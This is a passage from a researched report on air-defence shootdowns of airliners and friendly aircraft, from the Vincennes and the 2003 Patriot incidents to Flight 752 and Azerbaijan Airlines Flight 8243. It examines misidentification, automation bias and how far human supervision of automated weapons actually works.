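The crew of the Sides, about 33 kilometres from the Vincennes, interpreted the same aircraft differently. Two of them thought it was a regular airline service they knew as the "Haj flight". Their captain judged it no threat because of its path, the absence of fighter radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. The investigation's timeline does not show either view reaching the Vincennes. The contrast supports the idea that the gunfight shaped what the Vincennes crew perceived, although the Sides also had less to fear because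 the airliner was not heading for it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

### Criticism of the ship

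The first official account repeated the crew's errors. On the day of the shooting, Crowe described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. All three details were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported after the investigation. President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988).

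According to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran accused the United States of recklessness after repeated provocation, and some analysts blamed an overly aggressive captain. In its pleading to the International Court of Justice, Iran said the airliner was in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters. The Fogarty report's figures support this, since the wreckage fell about 12 kilometres east of Iran's Hengham Island and Iran claimed a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres). The first missile struck the airliner about 15 kilometres almost due north of the Vincennes, which puts the cruiser roughly 19 kilometres from the island. The cruiser was therefore probably in Iranian waters too, although its crew told the airliner that it was in international waters. The rules of engagement allowed ships to enter Iranian waters in self-defence or in pursuit of an attacker, so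 the cruiser's position did not necessarily breach them.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and recommended no disciplinary action. Crist wanted to censure the air-warfare adviser for not checking his reports, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. That is fair criticism of the Bandar Abbas control tower, which did not warn the pilot, but it does not explain why the crew thought a climbing aircraft was diving.

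Iran asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the United States. In March 1989 the council instead deplored the aircraft's accidental destruction caused by "errors in identification", according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

### The settlement and the changes in procedure

In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. It has never formally apologised, and some of the cruiser's crew later received medals, according to Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018).

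Crist said he would have the task force correct its criteria for recognising commercial aircraft and its standing order to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy. The task force also reworded its warnings. Fogarty wanted each to include the aircraft's transponder code and its position relative to a landmark, but Crist considered the new wording adequate.

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but he asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, to find a way to make the listening window follow the selected aircraft, and to train crews against practice targets that flew like airliners. Carlucci approved the recommendations as amended and sent them to the Navy for action.

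ICAO's council called for better coordination between civil flights and military forces. It also urged governments to ratify an amendment to the main civil aviation treaty requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft.

### Would a machine have held fire?

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The Aegis data showed an aircraft climbing inside a civil airway, with a Mode III code and no Mode II reply. Stress could not have led software working from the same data to confuse range with altitude.

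But the correct data did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil routes. The airliner's speed of about 380 knots was slightly above an Airbus's usual climbing speed and within an F-14's normal patrol speed range. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Software that followed the standing order would also have started from that label.

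If a machine had instead been programmed to fire on any unidentified aircraft from Iran that kept approaching after several warnings, the airliner would have met every condition. Its altitude and transponder code would have made no difference, because the rule did not depend on them.

That machine would also have fired sooner. Rogers had told the task force that he would fire at 37 kilometres unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar, and more than a minute passed before he turned the key. If someone had checked the height display during that minute, the airliner might have been saved.

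So accurate sensors would have helped a machine only if its instructions used their measurements. Rogers was also defending two crewed ships, which could justify firing on weaker evidence than a drone with nobody to protect would need.

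## Patriot missile batteries, 2003: people supervising an automated system

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, the computers of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system labelled friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews believed the labels. Within eleven days, Patriot missiles destroyed a British jet and an American one, killing three people. In the same period, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the pilot's aircraft.

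### How Patriot labels a target, and who fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with two operators. Its computer sorts the objects the radar detects into categories such as aircraft, ballistic missile, cruise missile and anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals). *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automation in air defence, says the sorting depends on how the object flies, where it came from and whether it follows the airspace rules. The operators see a symbol for the category the computer assigns.

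Designers have to decide how broadly to define each category. If the definition of an anti-radiation missile is too narrow, the computer will miss one that flies slightly slower than expected or arrives from an unusual angle, but if the definition is too broad, it will classify some aircraft as missiles.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

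*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic that could be mistaken for a missile, and in early studies Hawley found its software unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

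That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley recalls that the Army came home with too much faith in the system, then cut its operators' training and put less experienced crews at the consoles. Hawley warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. By Hawley's account, one of the Army's investigators later said the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

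Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But over the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were watching these aircraft, and the Board estimated that the units had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

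Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in the whole war, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. That share is high despite the low rate per sortie because nearly everything in the air was harmless, as in the invented example of 200 contacts.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

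The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the crew. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria for this classification were far too broad. The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they could have limited them to the known threat from Iraq, so the criteria also fitted a jet descending towards its base.

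The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and received no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The set had worked when ground staff tested it before the engines started. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, Mode 1, which might have served as a backup, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

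The battery also had little information from outside. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry and the Joint Chiefs' manual both call operating this way "autonomous", although the crew were still at the console.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

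### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that destroyed it, but nobody was hurt. Although the Patriot crew had not fired, CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* counted the episode among three known cases in which Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. Pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding the American missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

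White died on 2 April, when a Patriot missile hit his F/A-18 near Karbala. By then, as a safeguard, commanders had put the launchers on standby while keeping the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until somebody had checked again.

Hawley describes how the safeguard failed. A battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters wanted to be prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile flew towards the supposed target and switched on its radar seeker, which found White's aircraft instead.

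Ding traces the false track to Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft. The radars' pulses could combine to produce a "ghost" missile. Ding considers faulty IFF central to all three incidents, but it seems less important in this one because nobody would expect an IFF reply from a missile, real or false.

In other accounts, people played a larger part in the decision. US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 CNA report, which states that the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In Hawley's account nobody decided to fire,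 whereas in CNA's the operator did, but only by accepting what the computer had recommended.

In both accounts, people had a chance to stop the missile after launch. The Army's board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to stop it and recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board was judging with hindsight. Operators generally have only a few seconds to veto an automatic shot, according to Bode and Watts.

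### Why the veto added so little

A person has nominal control of a weapon if they have the authority and a switch to stop it. Their control is effective only if they could realistically notice that the system is wrong and act in time. According to Bode and Watts, this requires the operator to understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, to know what is going on around them, and to be able to question the system's output.

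The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. Ding reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. The crew also lacked a full picture of the traffic around them. They had a minute, long enough to press a switch, but little new evidence to consider in that time.

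The crew's only check on the computer's label was the IFF query, but the computer already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew took the missing reply as support for the label, they counted the same evidence twice.

Suppose that operators can see only the computer's label and veto one shot in ten. Because they cannot tell which labels are right, they cancel on average a tenth of the justified shots and a tenth of the mistaken ones. If two shots in eleven are aimed at friendly aircraft before the veto, about two in eleven still will be afterwards. The veto reduces the number of mistaken shots only by reducing the number of shots overall, which weakens the defence.

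Three groups of operators agreed that the F/A-18 was a missile, but the radars were interfering with one another, so a single fault may have misled all three groups. A shared software fault could likewise lead several drones to make the same wrong identification.

A person who knows something the display does not show can be much more useful. The Register (2004) quotes a reporter who was in a Patriot command post, where the operators were staring at their screens, when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The technician had presumably recognised a false alarm that the operators had not.

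Long shifts make supervision even harder. After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over when it goes wrong. He calls an automated weapon with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

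Researchers disagree about where the main fault lies. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real dangers of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it. Ding places more of the blame on the designers and on how the Army bought software, which meant operators tried the system only when it was too late to change the basic design. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information.

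The Tornado shootdown partly supports both sides. A crew with the habit of waiting would probably have spared the aircraft, but only by holding fire while an apparent missile flew at them. With a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile, they might never have faced that choice. A drone has no crew to protect, so waiting should be easier. Larry Lewis, who wrote CNA's 2019 report, recommends accepting the risk to an uncrewed system and moving it closer until it is clear whether there is a threat.

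### Experiments with AI advice

The Patriot cases cannot show how common automation bias is, because investigators study the shots that went wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) measured people's reliance on advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

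Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

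People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology until they learn more about its limits. Participants who had done well in practice changed their answers less often, and descriptions of extensive testing made people more willing to follow advice.

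These rates measure how often people relied on the machine, including when its advice was good, so a group that switched more often did not necessarily trust it too much. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures in a survey, with nobody's life at stake.

A later study used future officers and counted the mistakes separately. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, the results were:

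| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and background and trust in AI. The first two rows appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included an AI adviser, so 702 people would produce about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the study's 1,592.

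Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as a sign that both groups distrust algorithms. That reading is doubtful if the shares cover all those rounds. About half of the advice was correct, so the row would then include many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but the study cannot show that military training caused it. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They also responded more to the adviser's description, switching nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. The cadets' approach is sensible if the description is accurate, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had also heard that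 their system was reliable.

Participants had an easier task than a Patriot crew in one respect, because they looked at the aircraft and made up their own minds before receiving any advice. A Patriot crew saw the computer's label first and had no picture to compare it with. The experiments also tested only whether people would adopt a wrong answer, not whether a human on the loop, who supervises a machine, would stop it from acting on one.

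Better software may not make people check more carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A system that makes one mistake in thousands of tracks gives operators little practice in catching mistakes.

### What the inquiries changed

The first change came during the war. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve every shot. No Patriot fired again in that war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, which was fortunate because, as Hawley points out, there is often too little time to ask for permission. The restriction was still in force in 2017.

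The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the people who planned air routes and those who ran operations. The head of the RAF's Strike Command also called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

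The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. NATO's standard is now the newer Mode 5. The Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of data between air-defence systems, and changes to Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control.

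The Army updated the software and displays and increased oversight of decisions to fire. Instructors began teaching trainees about incidents like those of 2003 and how to question the computer's labels. But Hawley found that, as of 2017, training was not much longer than before and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Crews were still making similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

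A later Army manual, described by Brookings, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The manual-mode requirement protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003 the computers classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where there was only an F/A-18, so under the later manual crews would typically have handled both in automatic mode.

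## Two airliners hit during air-defence alerts, 2020 and 2024

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile operator outside Tehran launched two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. He apparently could not reach headquarters, and Iran's procedures required him to hold fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, but their rules let them fire in self-defence.

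Most of what is known about the launch comes from Iran, whose Civil Aviation Organization published *PS752 Accident Investigation* (July 2020) and a final report (March 2021). Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, appointed its own team to check Iran's account against public evidence and secret intelligence. The Government of Canada published the team's findings in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

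### Forty-three seconds near Tehran

About four hours before the flight, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for a US drone strike that had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the Americans to hit back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile launchers into position around Tehran. One of them, a Tor-M1, reached its site west of the city at about midnight. The Tor-M1 is a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and has a range of up to 16 kilometres.

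The crew of such a vehicle must align its direction system with north. On this vehicle it was off by 105 degrees (Iran's first figure was 107), which rotated everything on the operator's display around the launcher. Flight 752 was southeast of the launcher, climbing away from Imam Khomeini airport and flying northwest. On the display, it appeared to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, and heading for Tehran.

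The rotation did not change the target's distance, speed or height. Cruise missiles usually fly low and level, so the climb might have distinguished the airliner from one, but the Canadian team could not establish how precisely this launcher measured height. The airliner's transponder was also working, but the launcher may have had no equipment that could read it, because Russian IFF sets and civil transponders can use different radio bands.

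In Iran's final account, the radar detected the airliner at 06:13:56. The operator tried to report it to his Coordination Center 23 seconds later, but the message never arrived. After another 20 seconds without an answer, he fired. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization says that, under the rules, operators who cannot reach the Center, and so receive no command, "are not authorized to fire". General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by the recorded times 43 seconds passed between detection and launch.

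The first missile exploded at 06:14:56 and cut off the airliner's radio signals. The radar still showed the target flying, so the operator launched a second missile 13 seconds later. Experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have prevented a hit by switching off the radar guidance at any time before the missile arrived. Iranian investigators blamed the first missile for the crash, and neither country could establish how much damage the second one did. The aircraft turned back towards the airport, on fire, and hit the ground at 06:18:23.

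### Where Iran and Canada disagree

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and its admission set off protests at home. Both countries now accept that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat. The Canadian team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, and nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator fired without permission. The disputes are about how he came to be in a position to make that mistake.

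| Question | Iran's final report | Canada's team |
|---|---|---|
| Who was at fault? | The operator, through a chain of errors | The operator, his commanders and senior officials |
| When did the alignment go wrong? | During a 100-metre move at 04:54 | Unclear, because so short a move should not normally cause it |
| Was the launcher watching earlier flights? | No, it was on standby until 06:07 | Probably, given the state of alert |
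| How great was the risk to flights leaving Tehran? | Low | Much higher than Iran admitted |

Whether the launcher was on standby until 06:07 matters most for judging the commanders, though both versions reflect badly on them. Four airliners left on similar paths between 04:54 and Flight 752's departure at 06:12. If the launcher was active during that time, each of them would probably have appeared to come from Iraq, and the command post had four chances to notice something was wrong. If Iran's version is right, the operator had been watching his radar for only seven minutes when Flight 752 appeared, and had not had time to learn what normal traffic looked like. FlightGlobal noted that the Iranian inquiry never explained why the launcher became active at 06:07.

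Iran and Canada each had a stake in the findings of their investigations. Iran controlled the wreckage, the witnesses and the launcher's records, and its civil investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. Canada was seeking reparations from Iran, and outsiders cannot check Canada's secret evidence. But Canada's main criticism rests on facts that Iran itself supplied, such as the launcher's position and when the military approved the flight.

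Military clearance was the only precaution that applied to Flight 752. From about 04:00 the military had to clear every departure, so that air-defence crews would not mistake an airliner for an enemy. It cleared Flight 752 at 05:55, 19 minutes before the launch. The clearance could protect the aircraft only if somebody told the launcher crew, and the Government of Canada could not find out whether anybody did.

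Iran kept the airspace around Tehran open because its military had rated the risk of misidentifying a departing airliner as low. It rated the risk as high on four air routes in the west of the country and very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border, and it planned to halt departures if a conflict began. The low rating for Tehran did not account for mistakes by missile operators. After the shoot-down, the military repeated the assessment with those mistakes included and again concluded, implausibly, that Flight 752 had been safe to fly.

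### When the commander does not answer

A failed link to headquarters, like a missing IFF reply, is not evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The crew also loses its best source of information on civil traffic, so it should be less sure what the aircraft is than it was before the link failed.

There is a serious argument for letting launchers fire even when they have lost contact. Attackers usually target air defences first, and they may begin by jamming the radio. If every launcher holds fire when it loses contact, an enemy with a good jammer can disable a country's defences without destroying any of them. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming may have caused the failed call, but the Canadian team found no sign of it and thought it more likely that Iran's own alert had overloaded the network or the people running it. If so, contact is most likely to fail when crews are tense and expecting an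 attack, which is also when they most need somebody else's view.

The American practice of continuing under the last orders received would not necessarily have saved Flight 752. Even under a "weapons tight" order, the Iranian operator could have fired, because he believed he had identified the target as hostile. His display was rotated by 105 degrees, and he needed someone with a correctly aligned display to check his identification.

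Iran's rule was in effect an order to hold fire, and obeying it would have saved 176 people. If the target had been a cruise missile, holding fire would have let it through unless another launcher stopped it. Suppose the missile would have killed 20 people. If only deaths count, the formula from the earlier section on firing first gives a threshold of 176/(176 + 20), so the operator should have fired only if he was at least 90% sure that the target was a missile. If the missile would have killed 100 people, the threshold falls to 64%.

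It is hard to see how he could have reached 90%. He had a single track from a suspicious direction and general warnings of incoming cruise missiles, but 21 airliners had landed at the airport that morning, nine had taken off, and no American missile had arrived. It is less clear whether somebody who trusted the display could have reached 64%. He could also have called again or watched for a few more seconds to see whether the target was climbing, without necessarily giving up the shot.

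An order to fire on anything unidentified would have led to the same 176 deaths without anybody breaking a rule. It could also have killed people earlier, since the Government of Canada considered all four preceding flights potentially at significant risk.

Software that enforced Iran's actual rule would not have launched a missile, however alarming the display looked. That is an advantage over a frightened operator, but under a shoot-first rule the same software would have fired without trying to contact anyone.

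When a launcher crew beside an open airport loses contact with command, the sensible default is to hold fire unless a target is attacking the crew or moving in a way no airliner could. Continuing under the last orders is easier to justify where civil flights have left and missiles are already landing. Commanders have to choose between these rules before the link fails, and the people who program armed drones have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact.

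### Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flew from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, with 62 passengers and five crew. Russian air defences in the area were fighting off Ukrainian drones. Something struck the aircraft twice in quick succession at 05:13 UTC, as it was about to land, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). The pilots flew the damaged aircraft across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where it crashed near Aktau more than an hour after the strikes. Thirty-eight people died and 29 survived.

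The Kremlin at first blamed a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). Kazakhstan led the investigation because the crash happened there. In their preliminary report of February 2025, investigators described damage of the kind that missiles typically cause, but stressed that this was not yet a conclusion. Azerbaijan's transport ministry said that both engines had worked normally until the plane was struck and that there was no evidence of birds or of an exploding oxygen cylinder, according to Kun.uz's *Azerbaijan responds to Kazakhstan’s report on the AZAL plane crash* (2025).

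The crew had also reported losing GPS before they reached Grozny. Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* lists a Russian Pantsir-S air-defence system and electronic warfare among the preliminary findings, but gives no source for those findings. Kazakhstan's officials have been vaguer, referring in May 2026 to possible "external physical and technical interference" near Grozny.

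Russia admitted responsibility in stages. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, for the incident having happened in Russian airspace, but did not say who had caused it. In October 2025 Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft while the defences were tracking Ukrainian drones. He also mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system. By then the dispute had strained relations between the countries for months, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025).

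In April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation for the victims' families, according to Report.az's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026). A statement that year attributed the crash to an unintentional action by Russia's air defences, according to a short summary in Daryo's *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released*. By July Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was saying that every question about the crash was settled, according to Radio Azattyk's *Lavrov*.

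The technical investigation continued separately. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister said in March 2026 that all the expert assessments were in and that final conclusions should follow within months, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026). In May the transport ministry was still working on the investigation. Russia, whose missiles damaged the aircraft, has a seat on the commission and is helping to agree the findings.

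Far less is known about this decision to fire than about the one near Tehran. Neither Putin's account nor the investigators' early findings explain what the crew saw on their radar, whether they were in touch with a commander, or who ordered the launch. Neither suggests that a machine made the decision alone.

### How a drone raid makes an airliner look suspect

An airliner resembles an attack drone most closely when it is landing. It is low, descending and flying at its slowest, and heading for a city or an airport the enemy might well want to hit. Attack drones carry no friendly IFF and do not answer the radio, so a crew in the middle of a raid gets used to targets that do not respond.

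Defenders jam satellite navigation to throw drones off course, but airliners use the same signals to navigate and to broadcast their position. An airliner that loses them may drift off its expected route or disappear from the displays that would have shown it to be civilian. An air-defence crew that knows about the jamming should therefore give little weight to an aircraft being off course, since the crew's own side may have caused it.

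A raid also makes any unidentified aircraft much more likely to be hostile. Suppose that 30 unidentified aircraft are near a city, of which 27 are drones and three are airliners (these numbers are invented). Any one of them is 90% likely to be hostile, but a crew that fires on all of them will shoot down three airliners. Now suppose that the radar can measure the strength of the echo, and that 99% of airliners but only 1% of drones return a large one. An aircraft with a large echo is then only about 8% likely to be hostile, so even during the raid it is probably an airliner.

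Holding fire also risked less at Grozny than at Tehran, if the crew thought they were shooting at a drone. One attack drone usually carries a much smaller warhead than a cruise missile. If the drone would have killed one person, firing on an aircraft that might be an airliner with 67 people on board makes sense only if the crew is more than 98.5% certain that it is a drone. If the drone would have killed five, the threshold falls to about 93%. A drone aimed at a fuel depot or a crowded barracks could do more harm than that, and a crew facing dozens of drones cannot spend a minute on each. An order to hold fire on everything would have left Grozny undefended, but the city would have lost very little protection if the order had covered only large contacts near the airport.

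Grozny's air traffic controllers were talking to the pilots, so one telephone call to the tower could have identified the aircraft. The same was true near Tehran, where the controllers first heard about the missiles from the pilot of another airliner. In both places, controllers a few kilometres away knew what the aircraft was, but the missile crews either did not learn this or fired anyway.

### Closing the airspace

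The surest way to keep a crew from shooting down an airliner is to keep airliners out of range. Closing airspace does far less harm than a shoot-down, and after the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Dutch investigators urged states to close or restrict dangerous airspace promptly. States still tend to act late. Iran's controllers stopped using the four western routes about three hours after Iran's missile attack, and Iran published no warning to pilots until after Flight 752 had crashed. The US aviation regulator had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace at 03:40, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list. Aliyev said that Russia closed the airspace at Grozny only after the aircraft had been hit. States probably delay in part because closing the sky before a surprise attack would warn the target, and closing it for every drone alert strands passengers,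 costs airlines money and shows that the enemy can reach the city. The Government of Canada saw signs that senior Iranian officials had put defence ahead of civil flights. The need for secrecy ended once Iran's missiles were in the air, but Tehran's airport stayed open for another four hours. A drone raid gives less notice, and aircraft already on approach still have to land or divert after the closure order, so launcher crews need to know which aircraft are still in the area.

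## Fighter pilots who shot down friendly aircraft, 1994 and 2026

A fighter pilot can fly up to an aircraft and look at it, which the missile crews near Tehran and Grozny could not do. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

Cases in which one aircraft fires on a friendly one are the closest comparison for an armed drone. More happened in 2026, but much less is known about them.

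### Two helicopters that the fighter pilots did not expect

The Black Hawks belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and 12 other countries ran to protect and supply Kurds in northern Iraq. Coalition fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The helicopters were flying to Irbil, inside the zone, with American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser.

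Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, later reviewed the military's inquiries and interviewed more than 160 people. According to their report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), fighters were supposed to search the zone each day before any other aircraft entered it. The Army's helicopters had an exception because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone. Leveson, Allen and Storey found in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that nobody had told the F-15 pilots about the exception.

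The daily flight order listed the Black Hawks, but with the words "as required" in place of times. The F-16 pilots in the same operation had the helicopters' flight plans because their squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them. The general in charge flew with the F-16s, saw the schedules at their briefings, and assumed every squadron received them.

The fighter pilots and helicopter crews could not talk to each other either. The helicopters used the radio frequency for flights to and from the zone, and the fighters used the one for flights inside it. Even on a shared frequency, the F-15 pilots would have had to switch off an anti-jamming mode that the Army's radios lacked, and their procedures did not include doing this for Black Hawks. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radar on to them too often and had asked for a way to talk to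 the fighter pilots, but they got new radios only after the shoot-down.

### The IFF codes

At 10:22 the lead F-15 pilot reported a slow, low-flying contact 40 miles (64 kilometres) away, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*. He queried it in IFF Modes 1 and 4. Coalition aircraft had to change their Mode 1 code from 42 to 52 when they crossed from Turkey into the zone, but the Black Hawks were still sending 42. Their pilots routinely kept the old code, and nobody had told them this was wrong.

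The Air Force's investigation board blamed this mismatch for the missing Mode 1 reply. GAO disagreed, citing a later Air Force analysis. The F-15 should have displayed a Mode 1 reply, whatever its code, at the settings the lead pilot said he had used for some of his queries.

Neither the board nor GAO could establish why the F-15s received no steady reply to their encrypted Mode 4 queries. On the day of the shoot-down, the lead pilot said that his first query had received a friendly reply. Nine days later, he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment fault.

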